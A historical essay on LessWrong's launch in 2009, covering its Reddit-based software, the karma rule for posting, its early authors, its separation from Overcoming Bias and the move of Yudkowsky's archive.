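On 11 March, in *Wanted: Python open source volunteers* (2009), Yudkowsky asked for programmers with "a noticeable amount of time" to give. He mentioned that Reddit's blog had called LessWrong the coolest use of Reddit's code so far. He also said the code had little documentation and no unit tests, which are small automatic checks that each part of a program still works after a change. Volunteers would have to learn the code by reading it and write tests for whatever they added.

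Tricycle sorted the open tasks by difficulty and welcomed help with small ones, such as explaining on the registration page what made a username valid. It preferred to keep tasks that were large or that its developers had strong design opinions about. The biggest was a system for tags and sequences, which mattered a great deal for Yudkowsky's old posts. The system would let readers move to the next or previous post on a subject, let authors set up their own series, and send newcomers a chosen number of old posts each day. Yudkowsky said that an experienced volunteer could take this on, but asked people to volunteer only if they were serious, because Tricycle's developers would have to spend time talking to them.

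The replies were friendly but offered little immediate help. One person was fluent in Python and promised to start reading the documentation, but couldn't do much until the following week. Another was fluent but had no time, and a third was still learning. Someone else asked for wider pages. More people may have got in touch privately, but Yudkowsky was still asking for programmers in his progress report that spring, and wrote that "a day or two of work" from each would speed things up.

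The estimate of a day or two was optimistic. In the 2011 thread, Moore estimated that someone who knew Python and web programming could become effective in one to three days, and someone without web experience in three to seven. He added that programmers, himself included, were notorious for underestimating how long work takes. Bossavit thought that people could start quickly but that adding a major feature was "far from trivial". For instance, the program used an ordinary database in an unusual way, and the site behaved strangely for no visible reason if a developer forgot to start a separate caching program.

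Some members who could program built tools outside the site instead. Marcello wrote a Firefox extension that hid commenters' names and scores, so that readers could judge a comment without knowing what others thought of it. Yudkowsky wanted this feature on LessWrong itself but lacked the programmers to add it. Another member wrote a script that gathered everything a user had posted onto a single page. The member said they hadn't offered it as a change to LessWrong's code because they couldn't understand the code.

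These drawbacks lasted until LessWrong's later developers replaced Reddit's code in 2017 and 2018. The developers credited the code with giving the young community a stable platform, but found that its age, complexity and design had made it hard to extend.

### Who paid

The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute had both offered money for software in November. Reddit's code was free, so the remaining costs were Moore's time and the servers. Moore worked for Tricycle, which presumably paid his wages, but it is much less clear whether either institute reimbursed the company. Yudkowsky's guide for new members described LessWrong as "brought to you by" the Future of Humanity Institute and "hosted and maintained by Trike Apps", Tricycle's later name. Neither phrase shows who paid for the building work, and "brought to you by" may mean only that the institute lent its name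 and backing, as it had to Overcoming Bias.

Later evidence suggests that Tricycle donated a good part of the work. Around the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute told donors that it maintained LessWrong "with generous help from Trike Apps", so it was probably not paying the full rate. The company's founder, Matt Fallshaw, was also personally involved with the institute's successor. Writing as matt on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, he said that he had joined the successor's board in 2014 and spent nearly half of his working time on its projects. LessWrong Wiki's *Administration*, a page from the site's last years on the old code, lists the successor as the source of financial support and Trike as the host.

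One long-standing member later recalled that LessWrong's software had been cheap until the 2017 rewrite. That recollection may be unreliable, since the same member misremembered Overcoming Bias as a two-man WordPress blog, but it is consistent with the site having started with free code and one main developer. John_Maxwell once used System Administrator Appreciation Day to thank Trike publicly, since people on LessWrong otherwise mostly mentioned the company to report a bug or request a feature.

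## Opening the site to member submissions

For about a week after LessWrong opened, only administrators could publish posts. Everyone else could register, comment and vote while Yudkowsky and Tricycle watched for problems with the software.

### The launch dates

The GreaterWrong archive dates Yudkowsky's guide for new members to 23 February 2009 and the first post that asked readers for comments to 25 February. On the evening of 26 February, American time, Yudkowsky told readers of Overcoming Bias in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong* (2009) that a beta, or test version, was live. He wrote that he wanted to see whether the site was stable and how voting and threading would affect "the tone of comments". A week later, on 5 March, he opened posting to members. On 24 April, in *Less Wrong: Progress Report*, he described the site as still "emerging from beta".

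Sources give different launch dates because they count different events from this list as the launch. The *Timeline of the rationality community* says that Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February. The EA Forum says he founded it in "early March 2009", which fits the opening to authors better than the release of the test version.

Wikipedia's date of 1 February 2009 matches none of these events. On that day Yudkowsky was still posting on Overcoming Bias, where he had reached the third part of an eight-part story, and Tricycle was still building the new site. Someone probably knew only the month and entered the first day because a form required a full date. LessWrong's archive can make the site look older than it is, because it includes posts from 2006 that LessWrong imported later.

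### Questions anyone could answer

An empty discussion site is not very inviting, and most readers do not have an essay ready. Yudkowsky began by asking LessWrong readers for their "rationalist origin story", the event or fact that had set them on the path to becoming rationalists. He had asked everyone the same question at a recent Overcoming Bias meetup to break an awkward silence, and it had worked surprisingly well. He also offered a mock answer of his own, in which he dug up a silver amulet inscribed with Bayes' theorem as a child and dreamed of a woman in white holding a textbook on cognitive bias.

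The post has 414 comments, some possibly from much later. Over the next few days Yudkowsky posted three more prompts, "The Most Important Thing You Learned", "The Most Frequently Useful Thing" and "That You'd Tell All Your Friends", which have between 53 and 99 comments each. Hanson's first post on the site, "Test Your Rationality", was also largely a question and has 87 comments. He wrote that most people can find reasons to think themselves more rational than others, so he asked what real tests there are. The thread for bug reports has 674 comments, more than any of these posts.

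Comments had been earning karma since the test version opened, so anyone who had responded to these prompts by telling their story and reporting a few bugs already had some of the points they would need to publish.

Members started discussion threads as soon as they could post. "Closet survey #1", which invited people to admit unpopular beliefs, appeared on 14 March and has 670 comments. MBlume's "Welcome to Less Wrong!", from 16 April, has 2,000 comments. Members also started open threads for remarks that didn't merit their own post. The March thread drew 69 comments in about a week, and the member who started the April thread took this as good evidence that people wanted open threads even on a site where almost anyone could publish.

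### The forbidden subject

On 9 February 2009, in an Overcoming Bias post called "...And Say No More Of It", Yudkowsky declared a two-month moratorium on the Singularity, the idea that machines might become more intelligent than people and then rapidly improve themselves. He thought the blog had spent too much of the previous couple of months on such questions and too little on rationality. When LessWrong opened, its original guide similarly asked members not to mention the Singularity or artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, until the end of April. LessWrong Wiki still lists the guide under the heading "Topic that must not be named".

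Judging by post titles, which don't show what people said in the comments, members mostly kept to it. Only a few posts from March and April are plainly about artificial intelligence, such as one on a news story about robot scientists and one on Google's April Fool's joke about a thinking computer. In the last week of April, Anna Salamon published a call for volunteers at the Singularity Institute.

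The temporary ban on discussing artificial intelligence probably restricted Yudkowsky more than anyone else, since he worked on the subject for a living and had just finished a long public debate about it with Hanson. But it gave the new site a couple of months to attract people who cared about reasoning and had no particular interest in AI.

### From reader to author

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Posting now enabled*, set the minimum for publishing at 20 karma, which he explained as at least 20 upvotes on a person's comments. A new reader therefore had to register, comment and get upvotes from other people before publishing.

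In practice, someone could reach 20 karma by writing 20 comments that nobody else voted on, because every comment began with an automatic vote from its author. Yudkowsky knew about this and said that a fix was scheduled but "low-priority". The fix seems to have come about a month later, since he published a post called "Zero-based karma coming through" around 8 April.

Members worked out the details by experiment. One of them, swestrup, had 19 points and asked in a comment whether that comment would bring the total to 20 or be voted down as an attempt to game the system. Its score started at 1, fell to −2 within seconds and later returned to 1. swestrup then voted it down too, as a test, and found that members could vote against their own comments. Another member clicked "Vote up" on their own comment and lost a point, because the click cancelled the automatic upvote. Fetterkey doubted that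 gaming mattered much, because a successful cheat gained only the ability to post. swestrup published a post on 31 March, and it has 21 points.

People could instead ask Yudkowsky or Hanson to "temporarily bless" them with the right to post, though Yudkowsky asked people to bother him by default and did not expect to grant it often. Steve Rayhawk and Salamon probably got permission this way. Their essay, on whether bad ideas spread like diseases where hygiene is poor, was already on the site when Yudkowsky announced the new rule to Overcoming Bias readers in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong* (2009).

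Once an author had permission, their posts went up immediately. Members wanted to know what they could write about. Yudkowsky thought that posts which merely applied rationality to a particular topic were "a dangerous path to go down, at least for now", but he would accept one that said something new about rationality itself. He told members to "let the market decide", and reminded them that they were the market. He wanted them to be wary of supposedly rational arguments that supported their own opinions and taught them nothing, and to demand more enlightenment from posts that strayed further from rationality. Links were allowed if they came with a short description.

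Readers then voted on the post, and its votes and age determined its rank. At first the site seems to have displayed negative scores as zero, so an author couldn't see how far below zero a post had fallen. Vladimir Nesov downvoted a post as an experiment and saw its score stay at zero. Another member guessed that LessWrong had inherited this from Reddit, which kept the real total but never displayed a negative one.

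The last step was promotion to the front page. Yudkowsky intended promoted posts as a "filtered stream" for casual or busy readers, and under the guide, links would qualify only if they were truly excellent. Editors seem to have been fairly generous with original posts. Yudkowsky counted 100 articles since posting opened in his progress report of 24 April, while the LessWrong Wiki lists more than 230 for the same period. He may have counted only promoted posts, which would explain the gap. If so, the editors had promoted a little over 40% of posts.

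### What votes did to newcomers

In the April open thread, a new member confessed to having just held back a comment, out of worry for their "itty bitty karma score". The comment might have been too obvious, and a newcomer could not tell. This member wanted a protected period in which beginners who were making an honest effort could not fall far below zero, but admitted that the site had no practical way to tell them from trolls. Someone else in the thread had received at least six downvotes on a post and not one explanation. A third asked whether they were commenting too much, having noticed that their karma was high although hardly any of their comments had scored well. (That was the automatic vote at work.)

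The programmers could have made the scores less discouraging or more informative. In *Positivist's guide to voting*, a discussion from the same month, one commenter defended starting each comment at 1 because people "react badly to negative numbers and zero", and suggested subtracting the extra point when the site calculated karma. Another wanted separate votes for quality and agreement, so that readers could mark a comment as good but wrong. Like most requests that spring, this one had to wait until a programmer had time.

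Attaching a privilege to karma also changed how Kaj Sotala voted. He had noticed himself feeling driven to upvote a comment he found unremarkable simply because it already had a high score. Once posting required 20 points, he became much more careful and stopped upvoting some comments he would previously have approved. If others did the same, the 20 points became slightly harder to earn as soon as Yudkowsky introduced the threshold.

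Even so, 20 points was a low minimum. Within about six weeks some members had more than 1,000, and a newcomer who saw their totals assumed the site was a year or two old. By 2010 each vote on a post was worth ten points, and one member argued that year that the minimum was too low for newcomers' own good. Someone with barely enough karma could publish a first attempt, see it fall to −3, and end up with less karma than they had started with. The member compared this to dying in a video game without having saved, and thought such people might not come back.

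### Editors and voters

LessWrong split the work of Overcoming Bias's editors into three parts. Members needed enough karma before they could post, readers voted on posts after they appeared, and an editor chose which ones went on the front page. Editors still had to read posts, but they could skip those that readers had already voted down, and writers no longer had to wait for their approval. Yudkowsky accepted that his standards would have to be lower than when the old blog screened posts in advance, since annoying posts could be "downvoted into oblivion or not promoted".

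If an editor rejects a good post, or its author expects a rejection and never submits it, nobody else finds out that it was good. Voters can also misjudge posts, as readers had warned in November, but their mistakes are visible, and later voters can correct them.

"Closet survey #1" shows an advantage of the second method. It appeared about 25 hours after "Boxxy and Reagan", a post by the same person that now has a score of −5. An editor would quite possibly have refused the earlier post, and a writer who has just been refused may not try again the next day. On LessWrong the writer did try again, and "Closet survey #1" became one of the most heavily discussed posts of the spring.

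Readers could also be harsher than editors. James Miller had published regularly on Overcoming Bias, but his first LessWrong post of that spring, "Should we be biased?", has a score of −12.

Editors and voters judged people by their posts, but the karma rule had the weakness of relying on something else. Chatty members passed it easily. An outsider with one excellent story, like Kai Chang, would have had to spend some days commenting on other things first or write to Yudkowsky, so the new system was hardly more open to such a person than the old one.

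### Who wrote the posts

In November, several readers had doubted that enough people would write. The LessWrong Wiki's list of 2009 posts and their authors includes 279 posts from March and April.

| Author | March | April | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 34 | 35 | 69 | 25% |
| Hanson | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2% |
| Yvain | 21 | 8 | 29 | 10% |
| 62 other members | 74 | 102 | 176 | 63% |
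| All | 133 | 146 | 279 | 100% |

The list leaves out about ten posts, mostly unpopular ones or technical tests, and includes at least one notice that Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias. Correcting for both would slightly raise the members' share.

The two men who had written most of Overcoming Bias wrote little more than a quarter of LessWrong in its first two months. Members published more than three posts a day. If anything, there was too much to read at first, and by 8 March Yudkowsky had posted "Slow down a little... maybe?". In his progress report he wrote that the pace exceeded his "fondest hopes", and concluded that having to go through editors had put off far more people than he had realised.

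Most posts came from members who wrote more than once, rather than from hundreds of readers with one good story each, as Yudkowsky had imagined in November. Of the 63 members who wrote for the site, 28 wrote a single post, and their posts made up only a tenth of the total. Scott Alexander, who later started the blog Slate Star Codex, wrote almost one post every two days under the username Yvain. MBlume and PhilGoetz wrote 15 each, and CronoDAS wrote nine. These four each averaged at least a post a week, which was what Yudkowsky had wanted from seven recruits. But LessWrong did not depend on them as it would have depended on the seven recruits, because the other members together published more than two posts a day.

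Counting posts gives a long essay the same weight as a meetup notice. The members' total includes open threads, a link to a comedian's video, several posts about setting up a wiki and an announcement of a Facebook page. Scores give a rough idea of what readers valued, although people have kept voting on these posts for years. In GreaterWrong's ranking of the 50 highest-scoring posts of April 2009, 23 are by Yudkowsky, who wrote only a quarter of that month's posts. Two thirds of his April posts made the ranking, compared with a quarter of the members' posts. But Alexander wrote the top two, "Generalizing From One Example" and "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great", so the reader who had doubted in November that any "other Eliezers" were waiting was wrong in at least his case.

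Yudkowsky's explanation, that the editors had been the barrier, is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. LessWrong was new, comments had votes and threads, and short or light posts were more welcome. The established contributors to Overcoming Bias don't seem to have been waiting for more freedom, since Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Miller wrote four posts between them in the two months. Nearly all the growth came from people who had not been regular authors before, and a need for approval would have discouraged them most.

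A bigger problem with treating March and April as a test is that Yudkowsky was still posting daily, with 69 posts in 61 days, and the question in November had been what would happen once he stopped. He finished on 27 April with "The End (of Sequences)" and "Final Words". Replying to the former, one reader thanked him and proposed that everyone "cheerlead Yvain into posting daily". Between 28 April and midday on 8 May, according to GreaterWrong, Yudkowsky published two posts and the other members published 40.

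## Separating the two sites and moving the archive

Yudkowsky originally planned to publish the best of the members' posts on Overcoming Bias. He announced this about a month before LessWrong opened, in a post that the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to 27 January 2009. Every post would go up on LessWrong, where readers would vote on it. The chief editors would then promote the posts they approved of to Overcoming Bias, which would become "the front page of Less Wrong".

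This would have joined the sites much more closely than the hybrid he had proposed in November, in which Overcoming Bias kept its serious essays and the community site ran alongside it for lighter material and readers' submissions. In the January version, all posts started in the same place, presumably including Hanson's and Yudkowsky's own. Casual readers could keep visiting the old address and see only what the editors had picked.

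In the January plan, Yudkowsky also promised readers of Overcoming Bias threaded comments, votes on comments and an end to the limit of 50 comments per page. He thought voting was unlikely to "result in worse comments here". He evidently expected Overcoming Bias to run on the new software too, which would have meant moving it off TypePad. Once the new site was running, he planned to arrange more of his old posts into sequences, "and perhaps some of Robin's". He had also saved a last series, on building rationalist communities, to start LessWrong off.

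### The trouble with two copies

If a promoted post stayed on LessWrong and also appeared on Overcoming Bias, the same text would have two addresses. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that "Google actually hates duplicate content." Search engines tend to list only one copy of a text, which may not be the one the publisher would prefer. Links from other websites, which help a page rank higher, would also be divided between the two copies.

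His remedy was to move each promoted post from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias, along with its comments, its tags and its place in any series. This would have broken existing links to the post unless the software forwarded readers, and it would have moved any ongoing discussion in the comments to another website. LessWrong would have kept only the posts that no editor had promoted, although the shared tags would still have led readers to the rest.

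LessWrong's eventual arrangement avoided all this. When editors promoted a post, they only added it to LessWrong's own front page, and the post kept the same address.

### How firm the plan was

Yudkowsky wrote that if readers of the joined sites did not send in good posts, "we (Robin/Eliezer/Nick) may split off OB again". He didn't seem very worried, since the editors would not have to promote anything they disliked.

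One reader was more worried, and quoted that sentence back to him. The reader asked why a community format would lead more people to submit posts when hardly anyone except Hanson and Yudkowsky was doing so already. The reader liked commenting on other people's posts, but thought that writing good ones regularly would mean becoming a "Serious Blogger", who would rather start their own blog.

Another comment, apparently by Hanson, described the plan much more cautiously. The writer explained that Yudkowsky was developing a new website and would "tentatively" use his position as an editor of both sites to promote some posts from there to Overcoming Bias. Whether and how long this continued would depend on the posts' quality and relevance. Hanson seems to be the writer because the comment refers to Yudkowsky in the third person and sets conditions on what Overcoming Bias would publish, which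 Hanson, as lead editor, was best placed to do.

The two descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since both men expected editors to promote posts and both could imagine stopping. But Yudkowsky had written that Overcoming Bias itself planned "to transition to a new format". In the other comment, Overcoming Bias stays as it is and accepts some posts from Yudkowsky's project on a trial basis. The comment also requires posts to be relevant, so a good post on the wrong subject could be rejected however many votes it had. If Hanson wrote the comment, he had committed to very little even in January.

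### The name

In the January post Yudkowsky called the name "Less Wrong" tentative, although someone had registered the domain 48 days earlier, late on 10 December 2008. Readers had voted on the name by about the end of January. One told another reader that they had voted for LessWrong.com "not for its sound" but because it was easier to remember OvercomingBias.com and LessWrong.com. Issa Rice, who compiled the *Timeline of the rationality community*, had heard about the poll but could not find it and did not know what the other options were. It is therefore unclear whether the vote came before or after the registration. Yudkowsky may have registered the winner, or he may have registered a name he liked and then put it to a vote.

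Some readers objected to the new site's name. One searched for both names and found 47 million results for "less wrong" and 248,000 for "overcoming bias". People often write "less wrong" without meaning a website, so the new site would be hard to find. The same reader wanted a more distinctive name.

Another reader wondered what the name meant, since it seemed to suggest that the posts were less wrong than average "but still wrong". A user called grobstein answered in *"More Right" was too political* (2009), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter whose title joked about the obvious alternative name. The thread dates from the first days of member posting. Grobstein wrote that laboratory experiments had established that people make systematic mistakes, and that the name referred to the site's aim of reducing them.

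A third reader did not object to the title but thought the address should be community.overcomingbias.com. That would have suited the January plan by showing visitors that the two sites belonged together. It would also have put LessWrong on the older blog's domain, and if the editors had later separated the sites, LessWrong would probably have had to change its address and redirect visitors from the old one. With its own domain, LessWrong could become independent without changing its address.

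### From front page to sidebar

The plan changed within a month. When Yudkowsky invited Overcoming Bias readers to try the test version in late February, he mentioned in brackets that he had revised some of the plans for how the two sites would relate after "further discussion among Robin, Nick, and myself". He didn't say which plans or why, only that for the moment they were waiting to see what happened once LessWrong was up. The rest of the post, *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, was about how people had become rationalists, and many readers may have missed the notice.

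"Nick" was almost certainly Nick Bostrom, the third member of the editorial board. Yudkowsky had named the same three people in January when he wrote again about splitting the sites, and Bostrom is the only Nick among the most frequent contributors in *Misc Meta*, a housekeeping post from December 2007. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel was on the early list of contributors and Nick Tarleton was a regular commenter, but neither had a say in how the editors ran the blog. Bostrom's part in the decision is harder to establish, though his institute backed both sites.

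By 5 March, little of the January plan remained except links between the two sites. Yudkowsky told Overcoming Bias readers that the blog's sidebar now showed the five most recent LessWrong posts, "and vice versa", and that they shouldn't expect further regular summaries.

An archived copy of the front page of Overcoming Bias (2009), saved on 7 March, shows ten posts from the first six days of the month. One, by Yudkowsky, announces that members can now publish on LessWrong and links to several posts there. The other nine look like the blog's usual posts, such as a note on why a grocery chain lists the sugar in its pizza as "evaporated cane juice", and none seems to have come from LessWrong. The sidebar has the heading "Less Wrong (sister site)". Yudkowsky had also used the phrase "sister site" in January, but then it meant a site that would supply everything on the Overcoming Bias front page.

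The outsider who introduced LessWrong on MetaFilter on 6 March saw it slightly differently, calling it a "companion site" but expecting it to draw on Overcoming Bias's large readership as the original authors took less part in the older blog. That was a fair guess about Yudkowsky, but Hanson was still posting regularly on Overcoming Bias. He had also contributed two posts to LessWrong in its first days.

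Regular readers were confused too. Under the 5 March announcement, one asked how Yudkowsky and Hanson would decide which site a post belonged on. Another wasn't sure why there had to be two sites and asked whether everything could go on LessWrong. Under the January plan, the first question wouldn't have come up, because every post would have started on LessWrong and the editors would have chosen from there, but now each author had to decide where to post.

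The editors gave up on joining the sites, or at least put it off, before anyone had tried it. Yudkowsky had written in January that they might separate the sites if readers didn't send in good posts. But he had revised the plans by late February, when only administrators could publish, and he announced the sidebar links in the same post that opened LessWrong to members. Members had written hardly any posts by then, so disappointment with those posts can't explain the change.

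### Moving Yudkowsky's posts

Overcoming Bias held more than two years of posts by several dozen people, including nearly all of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality. LessWrong opened in late February with "no old posts imported as yet". Yudkowsky later wrote on his personal website that he had moved his old posts to LessWrong as "seed content", with forwarding from their former addresses.

Yudkowsky wanted better tools for reading long series in order, and these would be easiest to build if the old posts were in the same database as everything else on LessWrong. The posts also gave visitors something to read and newcomers a place to begin. Yudkowsky's guide for new members recommends 15 sample posts, all first published on Overcoming Bias. Fourteen are his own, and the other, Hanson's "Policy Tug-O-War", stayed there.

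When someone followed an old link to one of Yudkowsky's posts on overcomingbias.com, the server redirected the browser to the post's new address on LessWrong, so bookmarks and links from other websites kept working. Redirection also solved the problem that had troubled Yudkowsky in January, since each post again had only one address. This time the posts moved in the opposite direction, from Overcoming Bias to LessWrong, and each had to move only once.

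According to a version of the Overcoming Bias *About* page from some years later, each author kept the copyright in their own posts. If that was already the rule in 2009, Yudkowsky was free to republish his work elsewhere. But whoever ran overcomingbias.com had to set up the forwarding, so he needed Hanson's help.

### What LessWrong received

The LessWrong Wiki's list of the site's articles starts in 2006, more than two years before the site existed. It begins with "The Martial Art of Rationality" and includes a little over 200 posts up to the end of 2007, all by Yudkowsky. Overcoming Bias had published well over 700 posts in its first year, so most of its early archive stayed where it was. The list has no posts by Hanson, Hal Finney, Bostrom or the other early authors. A newcomer who browses LessWrong's archive for 2007 could easily conclude that Yudkowsky had been writing there by himself.

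Besides the famous essays, he moved an open thread, a notice of a meetup near San Francisco and a post congratulating Paris Hilton. He also moved *Misc Meta*, which refers to a new Welcome page in the sidebar, meaning the sidebar of Overcoming Bias, and includes a warning about a bug in a login system that LessWrong never used.

LessWrong has a copy of the notice that told Overcoming Bias readers about the new site. The original ended with a link to "continue reading" on LessWrong. The copy has 5 points and still appears among the posts that link to *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, the discussion it advertised.

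The same notice also has a page on Overcoming Bias that doesn't forward to LessWrong, so the forwarding didn't cover every page. Somebody may have left this page in place on purpose, because it had little content beyond a pointer to a post on LessWrong, or the person who set up the forwarding may have missed it.

Many of the comments moved with the posts. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, has an account called Robin_Hanson2 with a long run of comments that Hanson appears to have written under Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. Many begin with "Eliezer," because the old blog had no threading. In one, Hanson complains that Yudkowsky has misunderstood what he means by "signaling", and in another he mentions that his own latest post should clarify his position. Hanson's posts stayed on Overcoming Bias, so LessWrong has his half of the exchange only in the comments.

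The account's name probably includes a 2 because Hanson had already posted on LessWrong under his own name, and his older comments needed another account. Reddit's code required every comment to belong to an account, so the developers would have had to create one for each name in the old discussions.

These comments are the best reason to be glad the archive moved in one piece. Yudkowsky often wrote a post to answer objections to the previous day's, and someone who reads the series without the comments misses those objections. The commenters seem to have had no say in the move. LessWrong's guide reserves the right to "move, archive, or otherwise reprint posts and comments", but people who commented on Overcoming Bias in 2007 could not have agreed to this because LessWrong didn't exist yet.

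The date of the transfer is uncertain, but it must have been after 5 March, because LessWrong also has a copy of that day's announcement to Overcoming Bias readers. In *Less Wrong: Progress Report*, from 24 April, Yudkowsky counted only 113 articles on the site, far fewer than he had written for Overcoming Bias. Either he left out imported posts or he hadn't imported them yet. On his personal website he gives May 2009 as the end of his daily blogging at Overcoming Bias. That can't be literally right, because by March his daily posts were on LessWrong. He may have counted the two sites together, or meant the month when the old posts moved.

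### Overcoming Bias becomes Hanson's own

According to Hanson's *About* page for Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky moved to "a new sister blog" early in 2009, and Hanson then made Overcoming Bias his "wide-ranging personal blog for the next three years". According to LessWrong's page on Overcoming Bias, it was a group blog until LessWrong's founding in 2009, and other contributors moved to LessWrong as well. Their old posts did not move with them. If the contributors did move, it was more as readers and commenters than as authors, since the old regulars wrote few posts on LessWrong that spring.

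The change took longer than either summary suggests. On 6 March, the day after LessWrong opened to members, someone other than Hanson published a post on Overcoming Bias about people who look down on those who pay for the arts. It opened with the remark that "Robin is always keen to remind us how status-seeking humans are". The blog still had more than one author, and nothing on its front page indicated that this would soon end. Hanson's three years ran until 2012, so he probably made the change during the rest of 2009.

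Hanson had been blogging alone, but in 2012 he wanted more time to write a book, and Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined him as co-bloggers. Shulman had been on the original list of contributors. The next year Hanson decided he had changed his work habits and went back to blogging alone.

At some point after January 2009, Hanson also moved the blog from TypePad to WordPress, a widely used blogging program. He said the people who wrote LessWrong's software also wrote the code for his new site, which suggests that Tricycle did the work. The January plan would have put both sites on one program, but they ended up on different ones, and Overcoming Bias used none of Reddit's code.

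### The charge of a purge

Chris Masse, who ran the prediction-market blog Midas Oracle and had announced the launch of Overcoming Bias in 2006, saw the outcome as a purge. In posts that appear on the page *Robin Hanson*, he pointed out that Yudkowsky's old posts now redirected to LessWrong, while the four that Justin Wolfers had written in 2007 were still on what was now Hanson's "personal blog". He wrote that Wolfers seemed to have escaped. In another post he said that Hanson had expelled the LessWrong writers, who were now coding their own blogging software while Hanson worked on a WordPress theme.

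Besides the redirects, Masse objected to the idea, which he evidently took to be Hanson's, that the personality of a blog's main author defines it better than its topic does. He offered Freakonomics, where Wolfers now wrote, as a counterexample and called it "a real group blog success". It had kept to economics for years, its co-bloggers were still active, and it had recently invited new guests.

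Hanson replied that nobody had purged Yudkowsky: "He requested to have his old posts moved to Less Wrong." No other author had made a similar request. Hanson said he had not expelled Yudkowsky either, and that Yudkowsky had chosen to move to build a community with what Hanson called "fancy comment karma software". He also corrected Masse, saying that the WordPress code was not his own work. Masse added the reply to both posts.

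Hanson had an obvious interest in denying the charge, but Yudkowsky's account agrees with him. On his website Yudkowsky wrote that "I moved my old posts there", and he gave a reason for wanting to. The redirects also suggest that Hanson wasn't trying to get rid of him. Hanson could have deleted the posts, or left them on his own site and kept the visitors they attracted, but he forwarded the old links, which sent those visitors to Yudkowsky.

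The four posts by Wolfers also fit Hanson's version better than Masse's. If Hanson had been removing other people's work from his blog, he would have had little reason to keep posts by an economist who had stopped writing for it in 2007. Masse assumed that posts were removed by default, whereas Hanson said that they stayed unless their author asked for them, and that only Yudkowsky had asked.

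## Why Hanson and Yudkowsky parted

According to Overcoming Bias's 2008 statement of purpose, which nameandnature quoted to friends, knowing the common patterns of error could let us "work around them ourselves, or build social structures for smarter groups". Yudkowsky put most of his effort into teaching individuals to work around their errors. Hanson was more interested in the social structures, and in the motives that lead people to reject good ones. Neither man gave this difference as a reason for the split, but some readers soon suspected it was one.

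### What Yudkowsky wanted a community for

Yudkowsky had told readers in November 2008 that he wanted to start an online community of rationalists. After LessWrong opened, he explained the idea at length in a series of essays called "The Craft and the Community". Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences* lists them in order, beginning with "Raising the Sanity Waterline" and including "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" and "Selecting Rationalist Groups". By GreaterWrong's dates, he published six of them on consecutive days, from 26 to 31 March 2009.

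*Seq Rerun Church vs. Taskforce*, from a later series that reintroduced Yudkowsky's old posts, summarises his 28 March essay "Church vs. Taskforce". He argued that churches give people a community, but nobody designs them mainly for that, because officially they exist for something else. People without a religion might therefore do better if they organised around good causes, since the world has plenty of work that needs doing, and deliberately planned their groups to provide community as well.

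Yudkowsky named some causes the next day in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, available in a later book version on the website Read the Sequences. His examples included atheism, marijuana legalisation and the work of his employer, the Singularity Institute. He thought it took a little more rationality than usual to see the case for any of these, so each would gain supporters if people in general reasoned better. Someone who taught rationality to help one cause would also create supporters for the others, and would gain some from their teaching. For this to work, campaigners had to be able to stop talking about their own cause for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever", and stop competing for supporters as if there were a fixed number of them.

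Yudkowsky argued that hearing about a second cause may lead people to give more in total, even though a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. He said people don't treat their money as a single pot and like to spread their donations in case one cause fails. If a group cheated by using the shared teaching material without ever telling its recruits about other projects, the material could stop mentioning that group. He offered no figures to show that donors or campaigners would behave this way, and called the idea "idealistic and future-facing". In the nearer term, he hoped it would help supporters of such projects, who were few and scattered, find company. If they all thought of themselves as rationalists too, any given city would be much more likely to have ten of them.

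Yudkowsky openly said he had turned to creating rationalists because the Singularity Institute's work had bogged down. He expected many of them to have no interest in his project, and wrote that this was fine. LessWrong's history of the site, written by other people, gives AI a more central role and describes teaching rationality as a way to find and train new researchers.

Yudkowsky seems to have expected to find few colleagues on LessWrong. When someone suggested that he recruit from Google, Intel and similar places instead, he answered that this was "not nearly high-end enough". He was looking for people who had excelled at the International Mathematical Olympiad or shown comparable talent elsewhere, because the professional skills he needed did not yet exist. He wanted ordinary members to take a piece of what he had taught, extend it to their own problems, and report what they had learned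 in terms general enough for him to use. One member replied that Yudkowsky was a poor test of whether rationality helps in everyday life, since his job was to design a rational and moral agent, and few other jobs use philosophy so directly.

### Hanson on status and the costs of truth

On 2 March 2009, three days before LessWrong opened to authors, Overcoming Bias (2009) published a post by Hanson called "Status Affiliation Puzzles". He listed cases in which people turn down arrangements that an economist would expect them to like. Donors would rather pick whom to fund than offer a prize for whoever succeeds. Investors choose actively managed funds that lose on average. Organisations prefer a heroic manager to a decision market, in which people bet on how each option would turn out. Hanson thought people did this because they gain status by associating with impressive people, which they can't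 do through an impersonal arrangement. He wrote that most of his own designs for institutions had this problem, so understanding it was "of the highest priority" for him.

Hanson had long applied the same suspicion to rationality. His *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (2001) considers the usual argument for being rational, which is that outsiders can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent. He noted that the argument applies equally to groups, but that people don't seem to worry much about inconsistent groups. He suggested that people care so much about individual rationality because they evolved to treat it as a sign of mental ability.

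In February 2009 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this way of explaining behaviour, which Yudkowsky thought was too cynical. He discussed how strongly parents grieve for children of different ages. The pattern of grief matched the chances of later having children for a child of the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, better than for a modern Canadian child. Yudkowsky argued that if parents were calculating reproductive value, even unconsciously, they would use the figures for their own society. He concluded that evolution had given parents a real love of their children "for their own sake".

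Hanson objected that grief's failure to adjust to modern birth rates did not show that it was unaffected by everything else about a child's prospects. He accepted that one could distinguish the strategies evolution had built into people from those their brains work out, consciously or not. But he thought that most actions involve all of these, and that his moral judgements relied less than Yudkowsky's on telling them apart. He suspected that they often talked past each other because he looked for distant causes and Yudkowsky for immediate ones.

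The causes one focuses on affect what one does next. A teacher has to work with thoughts that a student can notice and correct, while someone who designs institutions can work with incentives and may not need to know whether people are aware of responding to them.

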